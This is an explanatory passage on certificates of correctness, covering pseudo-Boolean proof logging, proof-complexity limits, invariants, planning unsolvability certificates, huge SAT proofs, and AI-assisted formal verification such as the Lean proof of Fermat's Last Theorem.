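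*The Refutation Gap* (2026) emphasises that a certificate of optimality needs both a solution and a proof that no better one exists. Pseudo-Boolean proof logging can supply both. Its constraints are inequalities between sums of variables that are each 0 or 1. A clause such as "x or y" is a special case, written as x + y ≥ 1. The solver records its reasoning as it runs, using a few arithmetic rules, known as cutting planes, that let it add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, and divide them and round up.

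Consider a museum with three corridors that form a triangle and a guard post at each corner. Every corridor needs a guard at one end at least, and the museum wants as few guards as possible. If x, y and z are 1 for a staffed post and 0 for an empty one, the constraints are x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1. A solver proposes to staff x and y. It can certify that two guards are the minimum as follows:

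1. The checker substitutes x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, and confirms that the constraints hold and that the cost is 2.
2. It adds the condition that a better solution would have to meet: x + y + z ≤ 1.
3. The solver adds the three original constraints together: 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3.
4. It divides by 2 to get x + y + z ≥ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so x + y + z ≥ 2.
5. This contradicts the condition from step 2, so no better solution exists.

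Reverse unit propagation would not find the inequality in step 4, because if the checker assumed that x + y + z ≤ 1, none of the constraints would force the value of any variable. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, Le Berre and colleagues) gives a similar example to explain why the solver has to write out such arithmetic.

The main format for these proofs is VeriPB, which is also the name of its checker. *PBLean* (2026) notes that cutting planes can efficiently express arguments about counting and parity that clausal formats handle badly. VeriPB also has rules for symmetry. For example, if two delivery vans are identical, a solver can require the first to take the longer route, since swapping the vans changes nothing important. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses the format outside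 conventional optimisation, to certify that a planning problem has no solution or that a plan is optimal.

Koops and colleagues report that in earlier work on optimisation, producing these certificates, known as proof logging, could slow the solver by more than a factor of ten, and checking them could take about 1,000 times as long as solving. They improved VeriPB and the verified checker CakePB, which checks VeriPB's output, and tested the result on problems from the 2024 Pseudo-Boolean Competition. The table shows their median results for RoundingSat and two versions of Sat4j. It also includes the solver from the experiment that exposed Gurobi's errors, and MaxCDCL, to which *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts, 2025) added proof logging.

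| Solver | Added solving time | Checking time ÷ solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Sat4j, cutting planes | 2.6% | 0.54 |
| RoundingSat | 2.7% | 1.43 |
| Sat4j, resolution | 9.7% | 1.33 |
| Implicit hitting set solver | 10.7% | 5.88 |
| MaxCDCL | 19% | 42.94 |

The problems and checker versions differ, so small differences between rows from different experiments mean little. In every row, writing the certificate takes little time. Checking time varies far more, and the medians don't show some very slow cases. The resolution version of Sat4j prints learned clauses without identifying the earlier clauses that justify them, as in DRAT, so VeriPB has to search for those clauses. In the worst case that finished, checking took 338 times as long as solving, and three other checks ran out of time after ten hours. For the cutting-planes version, which writes out its reasoning, the worst ratio was 3.83.

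### Reasoning that still lacks certificates

Mixed integer programming, which companies use for scheduling and logistics, combines whole-number variables with continuous ones. Most of its solvers use rounded arithmetic and accept solutions that violate a constraint by up to a tiny tolerance. *RPX* (2026), which certifies changes that AI agents make to such problems, warns that exact arithmetic can lead to a different conclusion from the solver's when a solution is close to that tolerance. The solver's answer may then have no valid certificate in exact arithmetic. Bjørner and colleagues described proof logging for SCIP, a leading open-source mixed integer programming solver, as exploratory.

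Constraint programming solvers use specialised procedures for rules such as "all these values must differ". They have traditionally recorded only a reason for each conclusion, and users had to trust that reason. Newer systems translate the problem into a simpler format, such as pseudo-Boolean constraints, and prove each conclusion in that format.

Support for checkable proofs varies among SMT solvers. *Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) compares tools that can handle arithmetic and produce independently checkable proofs. Its final selection includes cvc5 and the theorem prover Vampire but excludes Z3. Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates, but it still cannot justify some steps. It marks each as a "hole", and the checker does not certify any answer that depends on one.

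Uncertified reasoning can also enter from outside the solver. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes an exhaustive search in which another part of the program adds clauses while the solver runs. The proof file labels them "trusted additions", and the checker accepts them without proof. *The Refutation Gap* acknowledges a similar weakness in its search for the smallest program that does a given job. The search uses a symmetry argument to leave some programs out of the formula. The DRAT proof shows that the remaining formula is unsatisfiable, but not that leaving those programs out was justified. VeriPB could certify the symmetry argument too, but this would require rewriting the problem as pseudo-Boolean constraints.

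## Which properties have short certificates

Better engineering could close many of these gaps, but whether every unsatisfiable formula has a certificate of reasonable length is a mathematical question. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) states the general form of this question for tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. The two versions are equivalent because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology.

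Their definition of a proof system is very broad. Any fast checker qualifies, as long as it is sound and complete for tautologies. *Complexity of Propositional Proofs*, a survey, calls such a system polynomially bounded if every tautology has a proof whose length is at most some fixed power of the formula's length. Cook and Reckhow's theorem is that a polynomially bounded system exists exactly when NP = coNP. The argument has two halves:

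- Suppose such a system exists. Then "is this formula a tautology?" belongs to NP, because every "yes" has a short proof. Any question in coNP translates quickly into a question of this form, so all of coNP lies inside NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout shows that NP also lies inside coNP.
- Suppose NP = coNP. The tautology question belongs to coNP, because an assignment that makes the formula false certifies a "no". It therefore belongs to NP as well, which means that every tautology has a short certificate and a fast checker for it. That checker is the proof system.

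When Cook and Reckhow wrote, the best known upper limit on the length of the shortest proof was exponential in every proof system.

The question is still open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof, with a formal version for a computer to check, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result shows that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that looks much like the determinant. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains why this does not settle P ≠ NP. An arithmetic circuit has to give the right result for all numbers, while an ordinary computer can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way, which leaves more room for shortcuts. Zhang (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade's view that P versus NP still needs new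 methods. NP ≠ coNP is at least as hard to prove, because a proof of it would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, every question in NP would have a fast algorithm, and reversing the algorithm's answers would settle the corresponding question in coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

### The same claim in different proof systems

Nobody has yet shown that every proof system has some tautologies with only long proofs, but mathematicians have shown this for particular systems. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that 11 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 10 holes. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) reports that Cook and Reckhow introduced the formulas that express this principle, and that these have been the standard hard case for weak proof systems ever since.

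The formula has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, 110 in all. Eleven clauses, one for each pigeon, require that pigeon to be in some hole. Another 550, one for each combination of a hole and two pigeons, prevent those pigeons from sharing that hole.

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Haken's bound also applies to ordinary SAT solvers, because they learn only clauses that pass the reverse unit propagation test, and a checker can derive each such clause in at most as many resolution steps as there are variables.

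With cutting planes, the arithmetic rules behind VeriPB, the proof is short, as *PBLean* notes:

1. Each pigeon is in at least one hole, so adding up the 11 pigeons gives a total of at least 11.
2. Each hole contains at most one pigeon, so adding up the 10 holes gives a total of at most 10.
3. Both totals count the same variables, so 11 ≤ 10, a contradiction.

Step 2 needs some preparation, because the formula only rules out pairs of pigeons sharing a hole. To show that at most one of three pigeons is in a given hole, the solver adds the constraints for the three pairs, halves the result and rounds, as in the museum example. It then repeats a similar step for each additional pigeon.

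DRAT proofs for the pigeonhole problem can also be short, because the RAT rule lets the prover introduce new variables. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 how to use such variables to reduce the problem to one with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, repeating the step until the case is trivial. An enormous certificate may therefore result from the format, and a consumer who chooses a checker's rules also partly decides which claims will have short proofs.

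### Inductive invariants

Programs, circuits and protocols move from state to state, and many specifications require that they never reach a bad one. The usual certificate is an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, is preserved by every step and rules out the bad states. The loop invariants in proof-carrying code are examples.

Take a 64-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, wrapping around to 0 when it runs out of room. The claim is that it never equals 7. The counter has 2⁶³ reachable values, and at a billion steps a second it would take about 292 years to go through them. The invariant "the counter is even" takes one line and three checks:

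1. The starting value, 0, is even.
2. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. This also holds when the counter wraps around, because 2⁶⁴ is even.
3. 7 is odd.

The claim itself would not work as the invariant. "The counter is not 7" is true at the start and stays true, but it fails the second check because 5 meets the condition and the next value after 5 is 7. The counter never reaches 5, but the condition doesn't exclude it. The prover has to find a stronger condition that a checker can confirm one step at a time.

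In principle, every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states it can reach. That set can be hard to describe briefly. Evenness describes it for this counter, but a system without such a pattern may have no description much shorter than a list of its reachable states.

There is good reason to think that some systems have none. Hardware model checking asks whether a digital circuit can reach a bad state, and Helmert and Schindler (2026), in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, note that this problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that it belongs to PSPACE and that every other question in PSPACE translates quickly into it. Suppose every safe circuit had a short certificate that a checker could confirm fast. Safety would then belong to NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE, so NP would equal PSPACE. Few researchers believe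 this. (The limit applies to certificates that a checker reads by itself, and a checker that can question the prover and tolerate a tiny risk of error gets round it.)

Even when an invariant is short, checking it may require a long proof. The second check covers every state that meets the condition, so for a complicated circuit it means showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. Hardware engineers use certificates despite these limits. Since 2024, the Hardware Model Checking Competition has required one for every circuit that a tool declares safe.

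### Properties of programs

As the packet filters showed, memory safety consists of one condition for each load and store, so its certificates tend to grow in proportion to the code. Proofs must be longer where safety depends on the values of variables, for example when an index stays within bounds only because of a calculation elsewhere in the program.

To certify that a program terminates, the prover supplies a ranking function, which assigns each state a whole number that is never negative and falls at every step. For a loop that subtracts y from x as long as x is greater than 0, where both are whole numbers, the ranking function is x. It falls only if y ≥ 1, so the certificate also needs that invariant, which holds throughout if it holds at the start, because the loop never changes y. The certificate is the same two lines whether the loop runs once or 2⁶³ times. For nested loops, the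 prover can use a pair of numbers, where at every step either the first falls, or it stays the same and the second falls.

Every terminating program without random choices has a ranking function, the number of steps left to run. This does not help the prover, who would first have to show that the number is finite. For programs with unlimited memory, Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no sound system can certify every program that terminates on all inputs, however long its certificates may be.

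Functional correctness means that a program's output meets a full description of what it should be. The length of a certificate for this property depends little on the length of the code. A ten-line program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. Proving that this program runs forever requires proving the theorem, which took 13 million lines of Lean.

Certifying a single answer is often much easier than certifying the program that produced it. Suppose a program pairs up ten people for a tennis tournament, matching only people who know each other, and reports that four pairs is the maximum. Its certificate could be a division of the ten into two groups of five, with no acquaintances between the groups. Each group can form at most two pairs, so four is the most possible. *The Refutation Gap* mentions the general form of this certificate, an odd-set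 cover. A theorem guarantees that one exists for every largest set of pairs, and the cover is never much longer than the list of people.

Information-flow specifications typically require that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. A violation consists of two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets and different public outputs, so no single run can demonstrate one. The simplest certificate labels every variable as secret or public. The checker goes through the program once and rejects it if any step assigns a public variable a value computed from a secret, or changes a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The labels take up space in proportion to the program, but the method is incomplete because it rejects some programs that reveal nothing, such as one that sets a public variable to s − s, where s is secret.

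A more general certificate treats two copies of the program as one system and gives an inductive invariant for the pair, such as "all public variables have the same values in both copies". This method works for more programs but needs actual proofs. The specification may also have to allow some leaks. A password checker reveals whether a guess was right, which depends on the secret, so a rule against all leaks would forbid every working password checker.

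### Neural networks and controllers

A robustness specification for an image classifier requires the network to give the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. A single nearby image with a different label refutes it. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding violations of such specifications is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Certifying that no violation exists is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as certifying that a formula is unsatisfiable. If NP and coNP differ, no proof system has short certificates for every robust network.

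The method that needs the least computation calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. The certificate is at most one range per unit, but the ranges don't capture how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so this method gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never both positive.

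Splitting the problem into cases proves the tighter bound. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −x. The network is linear within each case, so the prover can justify the bound with a list of multipliers, as SMT solvers do for linear inequalities. But each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such units could produce more than a billion. Developers can train networks so that simple ranges are enough, but this usually makes the networks somewhat less accurate.

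For controllers, a common specification is stability: the system returns to its target after a disturbance. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. It resembles a ranking function for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose that at each tick a controller replaces two errors, x and y, with x/2 + y and y/2. The distance from the target can grow at first. From x = 0 and y = 1, the errors go to 1 and ½. But x² + 4y² always falls, and the amount it falls by is

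¾(x − ⅔y)² + (5/3)y².

A checker can confirm this by multiplying out the brackets. The expression is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, so it is positive unless both errors are zero.

Every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function. With n variables, it has n(n + 1)/2 coefficients, or 5,050 for 100 variables. Nonlinear systems may need polynomials of higher degree, and the sum-of-squares certificates grow quickly with the degree. For ten variables, the certificate that a polynomial is a sum of squares is a 66 by 66 table of numbers at degree 4 and a 1,001 by 1,001 table at degree 8. Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstić and Pablo Parrilo published an example with two variables in 2011.

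A barrier function certifies that a system never enters a dangerous region. It is at most 0 at every starting point, above 0 throughout the region, and can never go from at or below 0 to above 0 as the system runs. In the example above, suppose x² + 4y² is at most 1 at the start and the danger begins at x = 2. Then x² + 4y² − 1 is a barrier function, because it starts at or below 0, only falls, and is at least 3 wherever x is 2 or more. "The barrier function is at most 0" is an inductive invariant, like "the counter is even".

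### Plans

A classical planning task consists of variables that are true or false, a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, makes some variables true and others false, and may have a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. It is its own certificate, because a validator can simulate it and check that each action's preconditions hold when the action is applied and that the goal holds at the end. Planning researchers do this routinely with tools such as VAL.

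The simulation is fast relative to the plan's length, but plans can be very long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 64 discs, that is about 18 billion billion moves, although the description of the task fits on a page.

A planner can also report that no plan exists, or that the plan it found is optimal. Simulation cannot confirm either claim. The organisers of a 2016 competition for unsolvable tasks had no general way to check a claim that no plan exists. To discourage guessing, they disqualified a planner from a whole category of tasks if it wrongly called one of them unsolvable.

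*Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) proposed inductive invariants as certificates. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a locked room, and the only key is inside. The invariant is "the robot is outside, it does not have the key, and the door is locked". It holds at the start and excludes the goal, which requires the robot to enter the room. The checker then goes through the actions. Driving around the building changes none of the three conditions. The robot can't unlock the door without the key, enter through a locked door, or pick up the key from outside. If the building also contained 40 other parcels, each in one of ten places, they could be arranged in 10⁴⁰ ways, but the invariant would not have to mention any of these arrangements.

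If the invariant can be an arbitrary formula, checking a single action could be as hard as the SAT problem. Eriksson and colleagues identified formats that allow fast checks, including binary decision diagrams, which work like flowcharts that test the variables in a fixed order. They also showed how planners can produce such certificates from their normal work. A typical planner explores states one by one and uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal, to discard states that can't reach it. The certificate lists the explored states and adds an invariant for each group of discarded ones. The checker confirms that every action from a listed state leads to another listed state or into one of those groups.

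The experiment used 702 unsolvable tasks and two heuristics. hmax ignores that actions can make variables false, and merge-and-shrink groups similar states together. For each task, the planner had 30 minutes and the checker had four hours.

| Heuristic | Solved without certificates | Solved with a certificate | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

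The losses varied widely by type of task. With hmax, the planner certified all ten sliding-tile puzzles it had solved, but only 20 of 54 tasks in the transport category NoMystery. Certificate size was at most proportional to the planner's running time, and checking time grew only slightly faster than certificate size. Eriksson and colleagues had optimised neither program, so these are results from a first attempt in 2017.

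To certify that no cheaper plan exists, Dold and colleagues used an invariant that covers both the state and the cost so far. Imagine a lift that has to get from the ground floor to floor 30. It can go up one floor for 1 unit of energy or three floors for 4 units, and it can go down for 1 unit per floor. A plan with 30 single-floor moves costs 30. The invariant is "the cost so far is at least the current floor number", and the certificate contains three proofs:

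1. The invariant holds at the start, where both numbers are 0.
2. Every action preserves it. Going up one floor adds 1 to each number, going up three adds 4 to the cost and 3 to the floor, and going down raises the cost and lowers the floor.
3. At the goal the floor is 30, so the cost is at least 30.

The proofs use pseudo-Boolean constraints, with the cost written in binary, and an existing checker such as VeriPB can verify them. Dold and colleagues showed how to produce them with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The estimate comes from a heuristic and must never be too high. When A* finds a plan of cost B, it has fully explored some states and only seen others. The invariant covers both: either the system is in an explored state and has spent at least the lowest cost A* found for reaching it, or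 the heuristic implies that the total cost will be at least B. The heuristic must come with a proof of this bound, but verification does not depend on A* being correct. Since B is unknown until the search ends, the planner uses placeholders for it and defines them afterwards.

Dold and colleagues proved that this slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that writing proofs slows the heuristic by a similar factor. The certificate is still as large as the search. Each explored state adds a constraint with about as many terms as the task has variables, so a search through a million states with 200 variables produces about 200 million terms, not counting the proofs. The lift's invariant is one line because someone spotted a pattern. A* would record the lift's position floor by floor, and if the task also included doors and lights, it might explore many combinations of them. Both certificates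 would be valid in the same proof system, so length also depends on how much of the task's structure the prover uses.

AI models have since formalised the theory behind these certificates. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in a library of Isabelle proofs, covers the paper by Dold and colleagues. The entry's author guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in formalising the material up to the soundness theorem, and Claude Fable 5 formalised the rest with little help. Certificates for richer kinds of planning need much longer definitions. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certificates to planning with actions that take time. About 7,000 lines of its formalisation, nearly all written by people, cover the abstract semantics of temporal planning.

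Helmert and Schindler translated planning tasks into circuits, with extra memory cells that record the cost, so that each action corresponds to one step of the circuit. Under this translation, certificates for planning are a special case of those for hardware, so planners could benefit from tools that hardware engineers already use.

An alternative is to prove the planner correct once, so that its answers need no certificates. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, did this in Lean for a version of A*, with an AI tool supplying some of the proofs. Their proof does not yet cover the code that reads a task from a file. This approach avoids enormous certificates but applies only to one program, so a plan from a language model or any other unverified system would still need its own certificate.

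### Claims that nobody has formalised

All of these methods require someone to write a formal specification first. *RPX* certifies that an AI agent's reformulated optimisation problem corresponds to the original one, with both expressed as sets of numbers and inequalities. It does not certify that the original set matches the customer's description in English. *PBLean* narrows a similar gap by proving in Lean that its constraints correctly express a mathematical problem. This is possible because the problem already has an exact definition.

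"This advice is harmless" has no such definition, so it has no certificate of any length. A developer can only replace it with narrower claims. Suppose a chatbot advises an adult with a headache to take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every six hours. The certificate for the claim "this comes to at most 4,000 mg a day" is one multiplication, and a checker would reject the same advice with "every four hours", which comes to 6,000 mg. But the approved dose could still injure someone with liver disease, or someone also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. The developer could add conditions about illnesses and other medicines to the specification, but the checker would then need a record of both for each person, and the proof would hold only for people whose record is right.

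## How large certificates get and what checking them costs

Even when a claim has an exact definition and a suitable proof system, its certificate may be too long for anyone to read or too large for most computers to store. The most extreme examples come from using SAT solvers on puzzles about whole numbers.

### Certificates measured in terabytes

One of these puzzles goes back to the mathematician Issai Schur in 1916. The player colours the whole numbers from 1 upwards and tries to avoid any sum a + b = c in which all three numbers have the same colour (a and b may be equal). Two colours are enough up to 4 but not up to 5, and the proof is short:

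1. Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 is blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
2. 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
3. 3 is blue, because 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 and 4 are both red.
4. 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

Three colours are enough up to 13, and four up to 44. In 2017 Marijn Heule used SAT solvers to prove that five colours are enough up to 160 and no further. A list giving the colour of each number from 1 to 160 certifies that 160 is possible. The certificate that 161 is impossible took up about 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. Solving the problem took about 14 years of processor time, spread over many machines, and checking the proof took about 36. Much of the checking time went on translating the solver's proof into LRAT, the format that lists the earlier clauses each step relies on. A checker that had itself been verified in the proof assistant ACL2 then confirmed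 the result.

A year earlier, Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek had settled a similar question about Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². They proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their formula has fewer than 20,000 clauses, with two for each triple, one requiring a red number and the other a blue one. The solvers took about two days on 800 processor cores, roughly four years of processor time, and produced a certificate of almost 200 terabytes.

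They also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, about 3,000 times smaller. It contains what a solver needs to regenerate the full proof, so it saves storage and download time, but anyone who uses it has to repeat much of the solving. They checked the proof with an unverified program, and Luís Cruz-Filipe and two colleagues later checked it again with a program verified in Coq.

A checker can process such a certificate in pieces. Heule, Kullmann and Marek divided their problem into about a million cases by fixing the colours of some of the numbers, and the solver produced a separate proof for each case. A checker can check these proofs in any order, on any number of machines, and delete each one after it passes. One more proof must show that the cases cover every colouring. For example, "5 is red", "5 is blue and 12 is red" and "5 and 12 are both blue" cover all the possibilities.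 If the prover left out the last case, every remaining proof could pass even though a valid colouring existed.

In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver to prove that any 30 points in a plane, with no three in a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside it. This took about 17,300 hours of processor time. Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues then proved in Lean that the formula given to the solver correctly expresses the claim.

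### Proof lines per line of code

Proofs about software were much smaller when people wrote them by hand. seL4 is a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system, and in 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves as a formal specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and runs to 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and 10,000 per person-year. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

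AI models have made much longer proofs practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs through a chosen entry point and check for crashes. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved them for the compiled machine code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

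Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports a total of 180 million lines, or about 750,000 lines of Rocq per entry point. OpenNET's Russian news report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives the same total and adds that a binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines but gives no breakdown. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

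In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching. Their main theorem describes what can appear on the console. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The proof took 102 days, including building the framework it relies on, and they found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work.

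| Verified software | Size of the software | Lines of proof | Per line of source | Per machine instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 | – |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 240 | 183 |
| One fuzz-test binary | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | – | 33 |

The xv6 ratios are somewhat too high because the 1.6 million lines also cover the shell and several other user programs, but the software size counts only the kernel. The proofs also establish different properties: those for seL4 and xv6 cover much of what the software does, whereas a proof that a library never crashes does not show that it gives the right answers.

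### Why proofs about machine code are so long

Part of the growth is a matter of style. Zoe Paraskevopoulou guided Claude Opus 4.6 through a correctness proof for one step of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, without writing any of the proof code herself. The template was a proof that human experts had written for a closely related step. The AI-written proof is about 6,000 lines long and the human one 4,200. The two steps differ in some technical details, so this factor of 1.4 may overstate the effect of having an AI write the proof. The factor is also small compared with the tenfold difference between seL4 and xv6.

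Most of that difference comes from the level of detail. The original seL4 proof is about C code, while the newer proofs are about the instructions the processor runs. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, but the newer proofs then have to justify everything the compiler did.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich give an example from xv6, which keeps its process records in an array of 360-byte records. To find a record's position, the C code subtracts two addresses, and the compiled program has to divide the result by 360. Division is slow, so the compiler replaces it with a right shift by three bits, which divides the number by 8, and a multiplication by a constant, which has the same effect as dividing by 45 when the processor keeps only the last 64 bits. With 8-bit numbers the constant would be 165. To divide 225 by 45, the processor would calculate 225 × 165 = 37,125 and keep the remainder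 after division by 256, which is 5.

The method gives the right answer only for exact multiples of 45. A proof about C can treat the expression as an ordinary position in an array, but a proof about the machine code has to show that the constant is correct and that the difference between the two addresses is always a multiple of 360.

Concurrency and hardware make the proof longer still. The xv6 theorem covers eight processor cores running at once, with interrupts, page tables and power failures, and it allows their individual memory accesses to happen in any order. A core may also read an out-of-date value because another core's write has not reached it yet, so the proof has to track which writes each core can see. For example, before a core takes a lock, xv6 checks whether that core already holds it, and the proof has to show that an out-of-date value can never make this check fail.

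Ordinary programs also depend on large libraries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux program from launch to exit. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before a program's own code starts, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller library used in Anthropic's project. Part of that start-up code compares two pieces of text. The glibc version of this routine used on the test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

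Some of this work needs doing only once. Leip points out that every later proof can reuse the checker and the formal model of the processor, and proofs about a library routine can in principle be reused for every program that contains it. The work needed for the first proof is therefore a poor guide to the work needed for later ones.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long mainly because Lean's library, Mathlib, lacked much of the mathematics it needed. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, but it relied on decades of published results, most of which nobody had formalised. Claude had to prove several deep theorems in the special cases it needed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, not counting those taken from Mathlib.

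Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof on Prove2Me, a platform developed by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. The platform keeps a graph of theorem statements, and an agent can use a statement in a proof before another agent has proved it, so many agents can work at once. Because a false statement can waste effort, agents usually reviewed a statement before any of them tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent had begun a proof that depended on it. If the error had gone unnoticed, it would have wasted time, but the final theorem could not have passed while it depended on an unproved lemma.

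Working separately also led to a great deal of repetition. Claude wrote an assessment of the finished proof, which Anthropic published alongside it:

- About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- Nearly a third of the project, measured in bytes, consists of generated text at the start of each file, which fixes Lean's settings so that the proof keeps working.
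- Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.
- A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, could not build the proof on his own machine because it ran out of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a 96-core machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, and that the build took nearly 20 times as long as building Mathlib on the same kind of machine. Few people own a computer that can check this certificate, although in principle anyone can check it.

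### Elaboration and kernel checking

Most of the build time goes on elaborating the source files, not on checking proofs. Elaboration fills in the details that the author left out. Lean works out the type of every expression, finds the lemmas that each command needs, runs the tactics and builds a complete proof term, which the kernel then checks. One command to simplify an expression may make Lean try hundreds of lemmas, but the kernel checks only the finished term, which may use three of them.

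By a rough calculation, kernel checking accounts for about 1% of the processor time needed to build Mathlib. If the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, and Mathlib takes a twentieth of that, Mathlib needs about 18 minutes, or up to 28 hours of processor time. De Moura's figure for checking all of Mathlib's finished proof terms, 100 seconds on eight threads, comes to about 13 minutes of processor time. The machines and versions differ, and a build leaves some cores idle, so the true share could be several times higher, but elaboration would still take most of the processor time.

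A consumer who receives a proof as source files has to repeat the elaboration, which means running code that the prover wrote. Buzzard used a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. If the prover sends finished proof terms instead, the consumer has to run only the kernel and confirm that the theorem is the right one. The file may be much larger, because the terms include what the source leaves implicit, but the prover does the elaboration. With the 1996 packet filters, too, the operating system received a finished proof and never ran the theorem prover.

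### Making checking cheaper

A checker that runs alongside the solver can confirm each step as the solver produces it. With Lammich's checker, certification added only 10% to the elapsed time, whereas checking Schur number five took more than twice as long as solving it. Dominik Schreiber extended the idea to large clusters in 2024. In his system, each solver has its own checker, and the solvers exchange useful clauses. Each checker cryptographically signs the clauses it confirms, so the receiving checker can accept a clause without its proof. On up to 2,432 cores, the median overhead was at most 42%.

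The checkers discard each step after confirming it, so no certificate remains. This suits a consumer who controls the machines the solvers run on. Anyone else has to trust that the right checkers ran, which gives weaker assurance than checking a certificate themselves.

A checker can stream a SAT proof, reading it in order and dropping each clause when the proof deletes it. It therefore needs only enough memory for the clauses in use at any one time, however long the file is.

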